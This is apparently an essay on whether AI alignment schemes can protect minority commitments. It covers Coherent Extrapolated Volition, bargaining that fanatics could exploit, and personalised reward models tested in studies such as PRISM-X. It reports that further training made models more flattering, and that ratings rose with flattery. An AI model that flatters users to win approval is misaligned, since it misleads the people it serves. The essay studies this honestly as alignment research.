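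Hollender and Kraiczy cite a 2025 proposal by Kim and colleagues for proportional alignment of AI. A model could give each group's preferred answer in proportion to the group's size, but if it chose at random, users would often get another group's preferred answer, as with the weekly plans.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a rule that includes everyone, called random dictatorship. It picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences, so nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. In a city of 100,000, Mira would have the same 1 in 100,000 chance of being picked as everyone else. Her recordings would be saved only if the rule picked her or someone else who wanted to save them.

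Mira might do better under storable votes, a system the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005 that lets people save votes for the decisions they care about most. If Mira saved 100 votes, she could defeat 99 film viewers who each used one. But she would have to give up her say on almost everything else, and 200,000 viewers would still outvote her.

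## Does extrapolating what people would want make their commitments agree?

All these rules start from what people want now. But many of the 200,000 film viewers have probably never heard of Mira's language, and some might give up a film if they understood what the recordings were. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should instead act on what people would want if they knew more, wherever those wishes agree. If more knowledge removed enough disagreement, the AI might be able to act for everyone without overriding anybody's commitments.

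He is describing a future AI that could reshape the world, not a chatbot. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online article, recommends CEV only to developers who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue a complicated goal. It advises developers to give their first advanced AI a more limited task.

### How the extrapolation works

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his decision, and says that in another sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. This second sense is Fred's "volition". To work out the volition of humankind, an AI would model how people would change under four conditions:

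- **They know more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- **They think faster.** Someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a simpler way after another week's thought. This condition also covers thinking better, as well as for longer.
- **They are more the people they wish they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating anyone. The AI would leave the murder out of his volition.
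- **They have "grown up farther together".** People form their views partly by living and arguing with others, so the AI has to predict those influences too. It shouldn't model each person as though she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell.

Four more conditions cover what the AI does with the results. It acts where people's possible futures converge, and leaves options open where the future depends on decisions nobody has made yet. It acts on wishes that support one another rather than conflict. It counts only the desires a person would want counted. It can also revise or replace its own method if people would want that.

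Some extrapolations are more reliable than others. "Spread" means that several results are likely, as when the AI can predict only a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" means that his wishes contradict each other, as when he might refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to him. At a short distance, he would readily agree. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance, he would find his own volition incomprehensible. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

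An AI could mistake a firm commitment for muddle. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would be indignant to find box A empty. Tomas may also refuse to treat his faith as an open question, and he might feel cheated to learn that he had kept his day of rest for nothing. The AI could then treat his wish as muddled and give it less influence. But he isn't contradicting himself if he has knowingly accepted the risk of being wrong.

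### How much agreement is enough?

Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement between people's extrapolated wishes. It increases when more people agree, when they feel more strongly and when their views are more settled, and it decreases when others clearly disagree. He suggests that, unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent, though he gives no formula.

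Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake.

This rule could save the recordings of Mira's language if most people would eventually regret losing it, even though hardly anybody cares about them today. Stopping the archive from deleting them would take less agreement than making it pay for a new dictionary. But the recordings would survive because billions of people would miss them. If Mira were the only one who would miss them, her opposition might be too little to count, however strong it was.

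### Why CEV might leave projects alone

Nearly everyone would want to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips, a standard example of what a powerful machine with a pointless goal might do. But people would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, however long they thought about them. Arbital concludes that an AI following CEV should protect people from the paperclip machine and let them choose their own toppings. If Mira's dictionary and Tomas's day of rest are like toppings, the AI should leave those alone too.

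The original proposal partly supports this reading. Yudkowsky suggests that people would want the AI to set a few background rules that work like laws of nature, rather than optimise every detail of their lives. These rules should be simple enough for people to learn and understand. He guesses that humanity would want "emergency first aid" from the AI and then prefer to decide its own future.

Arbital also discusses a person who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could let her choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. It would be less helpful to give a vegetarian pepperoni because she would enjoy the taste most, so in that example a commitment counts for more than pleasure.

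But leaving a project alone doesn't protect it. An AI that stayed out of disputes about dictionaries would also let the archive's director delete Mira's recordings. To stop him, it would need enough agreement on a rule against such deletions. Pizza is also an easy case because everyone can have their own, but Mira and the film viewers want the same storage space.

### Why CEV might erase them

Tomas keeps his day of rest, though most people around him don't. The AI may predict that he would come to agree with them after living and arguing with them for much longer than a human lifetime, or that his brother Pavel would return to the faith. Either way, it would find an agreement that the brothers don't have today.

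More knowledge could have the same effect. If there is no God and the extrapolated Tomas knows it, he loses his reason for keeping the day. Yudkowsky thinks believers have nothing to fear if they are right, because the extrapolation would reveal that some sacred text was the source of all goodness.

He also expects goodwill to produce agreement. When two peoples hate each other, their wishes cancel out, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. Lena's love for her brother doesn't add up with other sisters' love in this way, because they love their own brothers. Their wishes conflict only when two families need the same carer. People could still agree on the general principle that everyone should be able to look after their own family. The AI would then be following an agent-neutral principle, and how well it protected Lena would depend on exactly what people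 had agreed.

Yudkowsky also removes some of the safeguards within the 2004 text. Two days after writing most of it, he decided that he had confused a method for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a nice place to live. The background rules belong to the description, so he leaves them out of the method. He thinks they are complicated guesses that would be hard to remove later, and that a good method would lead to them anyway.

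He reclassifies the rules about coherence and influence in the same way. The method might still include them, but only if they don't make it too hard to improve. He argues that if every change required a compromise, people could hardly ever agree to stop compromising. So he thinks the method might need to let a strong enough agreement rewrite the whole system, possibly including the rule that makes it easier to prevent things than to bring them about.

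Yudkowsky accepts that if 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity formed one bloc and 20 per cent another, the larger bloc might exclude the smaller one, or make sure that its members grew up to share the majority's values. He doesn't add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he expects that at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong. He also would advise terrorists who were building such an AI, and were sincerely afraid of making a mistake, not to build in their own convictions, and he follows the same advice himself.

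He guesses that humanity would choose a bill of rights for itself. He also considers having one person look at the predicted outcome and decide only whether the AI should go ahead. Arbital describes another possible check, a veto based on the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project, a group that doesn't include Mira. If the result were vetoed, the AI would try again without the parts of anyone's volition that would ignore other people if given unchecked power.

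CEV therefore supports the hopeful reading only as a prediction about what people would choose. It would protect commitments that most people don't share if people would choose to let each other keep them, but it doesn't guarantee that they would.

### Would a better-informed Tomas still speak for him?

Philosophers have long discussed a version of this idea that applies to one person. On what Rosati (1995) calls "Ideal Advisor" views, a person's good is whatever her fully informed self would want her actual self to pursue. The fully informed self knows what it would be like to live each of the lives open to her.

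David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), doubts that one person could know all of this. Suppose Tomas's adviser has to know what it is like to be devout and what it is like never to have believed. If the adviser lives the unbeliever's life first, he will bring its doubts to the religious one. He could forget each life before he began the next and recover all the memories at the end. But he would then have to compare the lives, and it isn't clear what point of view would be fair to both.

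The adviser might also lack the limits that make a commitment worthwhile. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that these limits "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Mira gives up other projects for her dictionary because she has only one life. An adviser who had lived thousands of lives might not see why anyone would spend thirty years on a single book.

Sobel also worried that such an adviser might find the real person's life so poor by comparison that he would recommend ending it. A reader commenting on Arbital suggested limiting the adviser to knowledge and skills the person could gain with enough time and resources. This would keep the adviser closer to Tomas, but it is stricter than Yudkowsky's version, which allows a mind with more neurons and computing power.

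Even a well-designed adviser might have no authority over the real person. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Murphy compares her doubt about the adviser's authority with an objection to Rawls, who asked what principles people would accept in an imaginary choice. The objection was that an agreement between imaginary people doesn't bind real ones.

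Suppose the adviser has lost his faith and tells Tomas to take a shift on his day of rest. If the adviser can show that the scripture Tomas relies on is a mistranslation, he gives Tomas a reason connected to something Tomas already cares about. If he says only that Tomas would agree after a thousand years, Tomas can reasonably ask why that should matter to him now. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the idea behind this reply, which is that the goals we use to judge how well someone's life goes must not be completely alien to her own.

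An AI could treat the adviser's judgment as evidence about what is good for Tomas, without treating it as final. But it would still have to decide how to construct the adviser. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the future after advanced AI, lists some of the choices: how to resolve contradictions, how much weight to give first intuitions, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far a person is willing to move from her present views.

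Suppose one procedure has Tomas spend a century studying with teachers of his faith, and another has him spend it with sceptics. Neither group tells him anything false. He might finish one with deeper faith and the other with none. If the AI asks the present Tomas which procedure to use, he may not know, or he may choose the teachers because he expects them to confirm what he believes. If it asks the extrapolated Tomas, each procedure gives a different version of him, and each version may endorse the procedure that produced him.

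Yudkowsky agrees that the AI can't define wisdom by asking a wiser self. It has to start from Tomas as he is now and let each improved version guide the next. Every version is then linked to Tomas, but many small steps can still produce someone very different from him, and a different first step might lead to a different result. Forethought suspects that many people would see their idealised self as "an undesirably alien creature", an idea the writer Joe Carlsmith has discussed at greater length. If the facts don't determine which procedure is right, Tomas may have to decide for himself how much authority to give any of these selves.

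Yudkowsky recommends a much shorter extrapolation between friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a very powerful AI, but the rule for friends would suit an ordinary assistant, which could point out the mistranslation to Tomas and then let him decide.

### Does reflection bring people's values together?

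People already agree about many things, including the value of health, wealth and autonomy. Many moral disputes also depend on facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Forethought accepts this but doubts that agreement would last as people became more powerful.

Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them may hide disagreement about what they are for. Suppose one person thinks a good life consists of pleasure and another thinks it consists of getting what one wants. Both would support curing diseases. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for constant bliss in which people hardly wanted anything, which the second might consider a disaster.

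Some past agreement also came from pressure rather than reflection. The Mormon Church ended its support for plural marriage in 1890, after intense pressure from the United States government, and Forethought reports that most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. An AI that modelled people growing up together would have to decide whether to include such pressure. Yudkowsky says it might leave out some social influences, but the choice would depend on what people wanted included.

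Forethought compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same place are still close together after 10 metres, whichever way they go, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles. Moral reflection so far may be like the first 10 metres, so people whose views are close now could still come to disagree widely after much more reflection.

A simple model shows that whether people converge depends on whether good arguments pull them all towards the same place. Suppose a person moves 1 metre left or right at random at each step. After n steps, her typical distance from the start is √n metres, or 100 metres after 10,000 steps. Now suppose that, before each random move, good arguments also move her 1 per cent of the way towards a point that is the same for everyone. Her typical distance from that point then levels off at about 7 metres, however long she walks.

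Forethought sees little reason to expect people's views to converge if there are no objective moral facts. Even two people who became utilitarians might disagree about which experiences were best. If there are objective moral facts, convergence is more likely, but the truth might seem so strange that people wouldn't act on it, or would avoid learning it. These arguments are about what might happen after extremely long reflection, which nobody has been able to observe.

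Agreement wouldn't necessarily be good for commitments. In one of Forethought's examples, you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but suspect that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over anyone else. You might not want to follow that future self's advice. Lena could say the same about her brother. If everyone's reflection led to strict impartiality, CEV would have the agreement it needs, but Lena would lose her special reason to care for him. If everyone instead agreed that people may put their own families first, she would keep that reason but might still have to compete with other families for the same carer.

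### Bargaining with people who want to hurt others

If people's extrapolated wishes still conflict, delegates could bargain on their behalf. Arbital suggests adapting the "parliamentary model", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom designed for someone unsure which ethical theory is right. In the adapted version, each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate as though failing to agree would lead to the random dictatorship described earlier. This threat is meant to help minorities, since even a large majority would make concessions to avoid a small chance of losing everything.

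Cederborg (2023) points out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the threat is most useful to people who want to hurt others. He imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else deserves terrible punishment. The worse the punishment they want, the more everyone else will give up to avoid the chance that a fanatic gets to decide.

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem in a note that he added to Arbital's article in 2023. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Heaven is worth 1 to the other 99 per cent and getting nothing is worth 0, then without a deal they can expect

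0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would let the 1 per cent have the entire future in return for not creating Hell.

If p is the fanatics' share of the population and Hell is H times as bad as Heaven is good, everyone else expects less than nothing whenever

H > (1 − p) / p

H has to exceed 99 if 1 per cent of people want Hell, and 999,999 if only one person in a million does. Cederborg thinks even a tiny group could reach its threshold, because a clever enough AI could always think of something worse. The fanatics could also demand more than resources. If Hell were 10,000 times as bad as Heaven is good, and 1 per cent wanted it, the others' expected value would be about −99. They would then accept a guaranteed punishment worth −50 instead, and the fanatics might prefer that to a 1 per cent chance of Hell.

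Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason not to bargain from a random dictatorship. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to build CEV, but he doesn't conclude that the whole idea is wrong.

Extrapolation might remove some of the fanatics before the bargaining began. Fred's wish to kill Steve disappears because he doesn't want to be someone who hates. But a fanatic who has no such doubts, and whose belief doesn't rest on a factual mistake, might keep his wish to punish people. Cederborg's argument shows that the bargaining rule would give such people enormous power, but not how many of them there would be.

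*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) argues that several obvious repairs fail. Removing the random dictator would let a united 51 per cent do whatever it liked to everyone else, even if it cared only slightly about doing so. If the AI could choose only options that made nobody worse off, it would have none, because among billions of people every option, including inaction, would be worse for somebody.

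Adding up utilities can also give one person control, depending on how developers put them on a common scale. Suppose they rescale each person's utilities to have the same variance across the options. Bob gives one option a value of 1 and every other option 0. With N options, his scaled utility for the one he wants is about √N higher than for any other. Someone who gives half the options 1 and the other half 0 has a scaled gap of only 2. Bob can therefore outvote 8 billion such people if there are more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, and an AI that could redesign the world would have far more than that. This scaling would help Mira if she cared only about her dictionary, but it would equally help someone who cared only about torturing people.

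Cederborg suggests giving each person some control over preferences that concern her. The AI would ignore such a preference unless it reflected concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting it. This would exclude the fanatics' wish to punish her. Like Harsanyi's filter, it would keep Lena's wish that her brother be well, and it might keep the missionary's wish to convert his neighbours. It wouldn't help Mira against the film viewers, because their wish for films has nothing to do with her.

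### Would separate extrapolations work better?

An AI could work out separately what each person would want for her own life and give her that. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a good final arrangement, but he wouldn't start with it. The programmers would have to decide who counts as an individual and how one person's wishes may affect another's, and nobody could correct their mistakes later. If humanity decides together first, it can still choose to let individuals decide for themselves, but he doesn't think it could go from individual control to collective control.

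He also worries about infants. A six-month-old doesn't yet want to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own mind might turn the baby into something its parents would hardly recognise. A collective decision could take account of what other people think a child should be free to become.

A collective decision can also be irreversible, which weakens this argument for starting collectively. If 80 per cent of people excluded the other 20 per cent, the excluded people might never get their say back. Yudkowsky himself mentions that a selfish majority might rewrite the system to include only its own members. Both approaches therefore risk making a mistake permanent, though under Yudkowsky's the mistake would come from humanity rather than from a few programmers.

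Extrapolating each person's wishes separately would remove some of the pressure to agree. Tomas could rest and Pavel could work, and neither would have to persuade the other or the rest of humanity. The fanatics could also lose their bargaining power, provided the rules gave them no say over anyone else's life. But the AI would still have to choose a procedure for extrapolating what Tomas would want, and he could still ask why he should follow the result.

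It would also have to settle disputes over anything people share. A fully informed Mira would presumably still want the archive to keep her recordings, and some fully informed viewers might still want the films. Even if each had an AI agent to bargain for them, somebody would first have to decide what happens to the recordings if the bargaining fails.

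## Would a separate model for each person solve the problem?

Tomas and his brother Pavel want different advice about the day of rest, and an assistant can advise each of them differently. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should train assistants to do this by learning what each user wants instead of averaging everyone's ratings.

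Gârbacea mainly objects that averaging preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. Hardly anyone sides with the majority on everything. If people divide 60–40 on each of ten unrelated matters, such as how formal or detailed an answer should be, only about 6 in 1,000 will side with the majority on all ten. Gârbacea thinks personalisation would help people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off.

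She answers several objections. Most users may seem satisfied already, but they have no personalised system to compare with, and average satisfaction can be high even when a minority is badly served. Developers can avoid the expense of a full model for every user by storing a small set of adjustments for each person. Some preferences, such as how technical a person likes explanations to be, are fairly stable, even though others change with mood and urgency. Most of her examples concern style, though she also mentions moral beliefs and attitudes to risk.

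### Three kinds of pluralism

Personalisation is one of several ways to avoid giving everyone the same pooled answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of "pluralistic" model. Suppose people ask whether to take a well-paid shift on a day they usually keep free.

- **An Overton pluralistic model** sets out all the reasonable answers, including the religious one. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a view that hardly anyone holds may not qualify.
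- **A steerable model** answers from a particular point of view, such as that of someone who keeps a day of rest. If the description is too broad, the model may produce a stereotype of religious people.
- **A distributionally pluralistic model** gives each answer as often as people in some population would. This is useful for simulating a survey, but Tomas would get advice that suits him only some of the time.

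*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism, in which developers steer the model towards one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a separate but related goal. A system could predict perfectly what Tomas wants but misrepresent how people in general disagree, and describing that disagreement perfectly would not ensure that it gave Tomas the right advice.

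### How a personalised reward model works

Few users make enough comparisons to train a reward model of their own. Developers therefore learn a few components from everybody's data and look for the mix that suits each person:

r_u = w_u1 r₁ + w_u2 r₂ + … + w_uK r_K

Here, r_u is the reward for user u, each other r is a shared component that scores answers, and each w is the weight that the user gives to that component. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapt this idea from recommender systems, which use many people's ratings to predict one person's missing ratings. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the same formula. Researchers call such methods "low-rank" because a few components have to account for everyone's preferences.

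LoRe first learns the components and the existing users' weights together, using the Bradley–Terry formula with r_u in place of the single r. For a new user, it keeps the components fixed and learns only her weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose one component rewards brevity and the other rewards warmth. A new user compares five pairs of answers, and in each pair the brief answer is 2 points ahead on brevity and 2 points behind on warmth. If her weight on brevity is w and her weight on warmth is 1 − w, the brief answer's overall lead is 2w − 2(1 − w), or 4w − 2. If she picks the brief answer in four of the five pairs, the best-fitting lead is about 1.4, which makes w about 0.85. Five comparisons are enough for a rough estimate of her taste only because the program already had the two components.

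*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that uses two networks instead of a weighted mix. The first, called an encoder, is trained to turn a few of a user's comparisons into a short list of numbers, a "latent variable" that stands for whatever unseen facts about her explain her choices. The second takes these numbers and an answer and returns a score. Because the encoder produces a range of likely values rather than a single guess, the system can also work out which questions would reveal most about her. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

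Poddar and colleagues tested the method on language with invented users. In one dataset, two users agree on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagree about the middle two. In the others, each user judges answers by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and the researchers removed the pairs on which all the users agreed. The table gives the percentage of choices that reward models based on GPT-2 predicted correctly:

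| Test | Pooled reward model | Model that gives a range of scores | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, only where the users disagree | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| Two types of user (helpfulness or honesty) | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| Four types of user | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

The middle column shows results for the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues described earlier, which can detect that raters disagree but not which side a particular user is on. In the experiment, a few comparisons could be enough to identify a user's type when there were two sharply different types. Accuracy was much lower with four types.

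### Do real people differ in ways these models can find?

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on the PRISM data, in which real people from many countries rated chatbots. They reported that LoRe reached 71 per cent accuracy with about four comparisons per person, compared with 62.5 per cent for a pooled reward model and 61.4 per cent for Poddar and colleagues' method.

These figures are unreliable. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRe's published code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. When the researchers corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than the general-purpose reward model it was built on. They report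 that, according to correspondence with LoRe's developers, the error affected the published results.

Eldagla and colleagues then built their own version, which splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The weights can be negative, so one user can dislike what another likes. If the personal part δ_u matters, setting it to zero for everyone should make predictions worse. The researchers tried this with 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons from five countries. Half of these people had made at least 225 comparisons. Accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The new model predicted choices about 3 points better than the general-purpose one, but the whole gain came from the shared part. For new users with five comparisons each, learning a personal part made predictions 1.2 points worse than treating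 each user as average. The researchers found no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

They also tested whether their method could detect individual differences at all. With simulated users who had strong, conflicting tastes, a user's own weights predicted 91 per cent of choices, compared with 52 per cent for a single set of weights for everyone. The method also detected an artificial disagreement they added to the PRISM data. It may still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that its text representation doesn't capture.

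People may differ less than Gârbacea expects in what they like about a chatbot's answers, or they may differ deeply about matters that the comparisons rarely cover. The second possibility is the one that matters for commitments, because ratings seldom concern them.

### Mira and the nearest common type

Even a question relevant to a commitment may not help if none of the shared components matches that commitment. Suppose a system has learned two components from its users. One scores advice by how much it would advance a person's career, and the other by how much rest it would allow.

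Mira has asked whether to accept a promotion and whether to teach in the evenings. Both times she preferred the answer that told her to decline, because she wanted the time for her dictionary. Each answer she picked scored 2 points lower on career than the alternative and 2 points higher on rest. Under LoRe's rules, the weights that best fit her choices are 0 for career and 1 for rest. The system has assigned her to the nearest common type, people who want an easier life.

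She then asks whether to spend a month's leave at home or travelling to remote villages to record elderly speakers. The two plans score equally on career, but the trip scores 3 points lower on rest. The system therefore estimates the probability that she will prefer the trip at 1 / (1 + e³), or about 5 per cent, when in fact she would choose it without hesitation.

Different weights wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a strenuous hiking holiday gets the same scores as the recording trip. Mira prefers recording the speakers to staying at home, but she prefers staying at home to hiking. Any set of weights, including negative ones, gives the same prediction for both trips, so at least one prediction must be wrong. More comparisons from Mira can't change this while the components stay the same.

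Engineers could add a component for work on endangered languages, but training selects components that improve predictions across all users. If Mira is one of a million users with equal amounts of data, correcting every mistake about her would raise overall accuracy by at most one part in a million. Poddar and colleagues' encoder has a similar limit, because it learns from other people's comparisons which differences matter.

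Tomas's and Lena's commitments are more likely to be represented, since many people keep a day of rest or look after a relative. A component could reflect these commitments if enough of the comparisons concerned them. But the formula still adds the components together, so enough extra pay could outweigh Tomas's day of rest.

### Telling the model about oneself

Mira could simply tell her assistant about the dictionary. One sentence can describe a commitment that no other user has, and she can add her reasons and any exceptions. The assistant doesn't need a special component to handle it, because a language model is trained on a lot of text about people who devote their lives to something.

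In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with training on people's ratings. They invited 530 participants from the original PRISM study back after two years. Each person talked to four versions of the language model Llama without knowing which was which. One was the generic model. Another was trained further on all the PRISM participants' pooled ratings. A third was trained on the same data but also learned a short code for each person from her own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the participant, with her demographic details and, in some cases, a summary of her past preferences and conversations.

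| Version | Chosen as best after one answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points out of 100 |
| Trained on pooled and personal data | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled ratings, and personal data added only about 1.5 points. Participants liked the version with a written description least, but largely because its answers were shorter. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, participants were no longer significantly less likely to choose it as their favourite than to choose the generic model.

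This is weak evidence against telling an assistant about a commitment. The written descriptions covered a person's background and general preferences, which is different from Mira mentioning her dictionary when she asks about her leave. The models were also Llama versions from 2024, and the result may not carry over to newer ones, because *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that whether a user's profile helps a reward model depends on the underlying model.

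Gârbacea recommends combining the two approaches, using written information for what matters now and training for stable preferences. For a rare commitment, the model would have to rely almost entirely on the written information. Mira can also read the sentence and correct it, which she couldn't do with a list of numbers.

### Commitments or style?

Researchers rarely test personalised reward models on anything like a commitment. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three benchmarks that it describes as widely used. Two are Poddar and colleagues' tests, one with two types of user and the other with four. Both define a person by one quality she looks for in an answer. The third, PersonalLLM, creates each user by mixing the scores of existing reward models. If those models all ignore days of rest, no mixture can produce a user like Tomas. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization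 via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes its shared components as styles, such as conciseness and formality.

Data from real people come closer. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) builds a benchmark from 723 PRISM users and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. It keeps only requests that a language model judges suitable for personalisation, and only pairs of answers on which five automated judges disagree. This removes many easy cases, but the judges can disagree about tone as well as faith. *P-GenRM* (2026) lists style, values, fluency, factuality and safety among the criteria in PRISM, so a method could do well on PRISM overall without learning anything about anyone's values.

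*PRISM-X* asked participants to have one conversation about something that represented their values, such as work, religion or family. Kirk and colleagues found no sign that further training helped more or less in that conversation than in the others. They also had GPT-4o play each participant, using her profile. Even when it saw the real conversations, it picked her favourite model only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. Simulated users are therefore a poor substitute for people in tests of individual differences.

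A test of whether a model respects a user's commitments would need pairs of answers with the same length and tone, where only one answer respects a commitment central to the user's life.

### Flattery, narrow information and old selves

In *PRISM-X*, further training made the models more flattering and more inclined to present themselves as a friend. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of flattery on a ten-point scale went with a rating from participants about 2 points higher. The pooled version had the same problem, so personalisation didn't create it. But learning from Tomas's own ratings could make it worse on evenings when he wants to hear that skipping the day of rest is fine.

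Gârbacea also worries about "filter bubbles", in which people see only what fits their existing views. After Lena turned down several jobs, her assistant might stop mentioning nearby part-time work that would leave her enough time for her brother. If it always made her present arrangement comfortable, she might never ask whether she still wanted it, a problem Gârbacea calls "value lock-in". A system with data on what Lena felt guilty about could also manipulate her, and one with data only on Tomas's working hours might infer his religion.

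Pooled training risks the opposite, making everyone's views more alike. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

After two years, 92 per cent of the participants in *PRISM-X* agreed that what they had written about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences, though nearly half made some changes when given the chance. This suggests that an old profile of someone's preferences can be useful as long as they can edit it, but it doesn't show how long people's commitments last.

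Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalisation". Under this approach, systems may freely adapt their style, tone and level of detail. They may adapt on value-laden or sensitive topics only with safeguards, including transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety information and protection against harm to other people must be the same for everyone. Users should be able to see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. Their explicit instructions should also take precedence over its inferences, so Mira could overrule the system that inferred she wants an easier life.

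Most commitments fall into the middle category, where the bounds are least clear. Gârbacea wants systems to challenge people's beliefs where appropriate and expose them to other views. Tomas might welcome that when he asks about theology, but not every time he asks for help with his calendar. Gârbacea also bases the categories on whether a behaviour affects mainly the user or other people too. That distinction works for tone, but a life's work often needs things that other people want. An assistant can adapt to Mira completely and still be unable to stop the archive from deleting her recordings.

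### Agents that bargain

Even if Mira and the 200,000 film viewers each had a personal AI agent that understood them perfectly, they would still want the same storage space. The agents could negotiate, as Séb Krier proposes in his essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone knew who had which rights, people would agree on an efficient outcome, meaning that no further deal would benefit everyone involved. In practice, Mira can't negotiate with 200,000 people herself, but Krier suggests that AI agents could make such bargaining cheap enough to be practical.

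Bargaining could find solutions that a vote between keeping and deleting Mira's recordings would miss. Suppose each viewer would pay 5 cents for the films, or 10,000 euros in total, and moving the recordings to another server would cost 3,000 euros. The agents could agree that each viewer pays 1.5 cents towards the move. The viewers would get their films and Mira would keep her recordings.

Sometimes no such option exists, and the agents have to divide something scarce. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for this in 1950. For two people, it selects the deal that maximises

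(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here, u is what each person gets from the deal, and d is what each would get without one. Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions:

- No other deal is better for one person without being worse for the other.
- People in identical positions get identical results.
- Changing the scale of either person's utility makes no difference.
- Removing options that the rule didn't select doesn't change the deal.

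The formula resembles Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities, but it counts only what each person gains compared with having no deal.

Suppose Mira and a film club both want the archive's 100 weekly hours on a machine that digitises old tapes. Each hour is worth 1 point to whoever gets it. If neither gets any time without a deal, the rule gives each of them 50 hours. But if Mira is already entitled to 40 hours and the club to none, the rule maximises (h − 40) × (100 − h), where h is her number of hours, so she gets 70 and the club gets 30. If the club is entitled to the 40 hours instead, she gets 30.

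Needing the hours badly may not help Mira. If every hour were worth 100 points to her and 1 to the club, they would still get 50 each, because the scale of each side's utility doesn't affect the rule's result. She does worse if her first few hours matter far more than later ones. Suppose her utility from h hours is √h and neither side has an entitlement. The rule then maximises √h × (100 − h), which gives her only about 33 hours. She has more reason to fear ending up with nothing, so her agent has to settle for less. This can easily happen to someone whose life's work is at stake.

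### Who has to pay whom?

When agents bargain with money, the starting entitlements can decide the outcome even if everyone's preferences stay the same. Suppose the recordings can't be moved. If the archive needs Mira's consent to delete them, the viewers' agents can offer her up to 10,000 euros. She refuses, as Williams's landowner would have refused to name a price for his lime trees, and the recordings stay. If the archive may delete them without her consent, she has to offer the viewers 10,000 euros to give up the films. She has only 2,000 in savings, so she loses the recordings.

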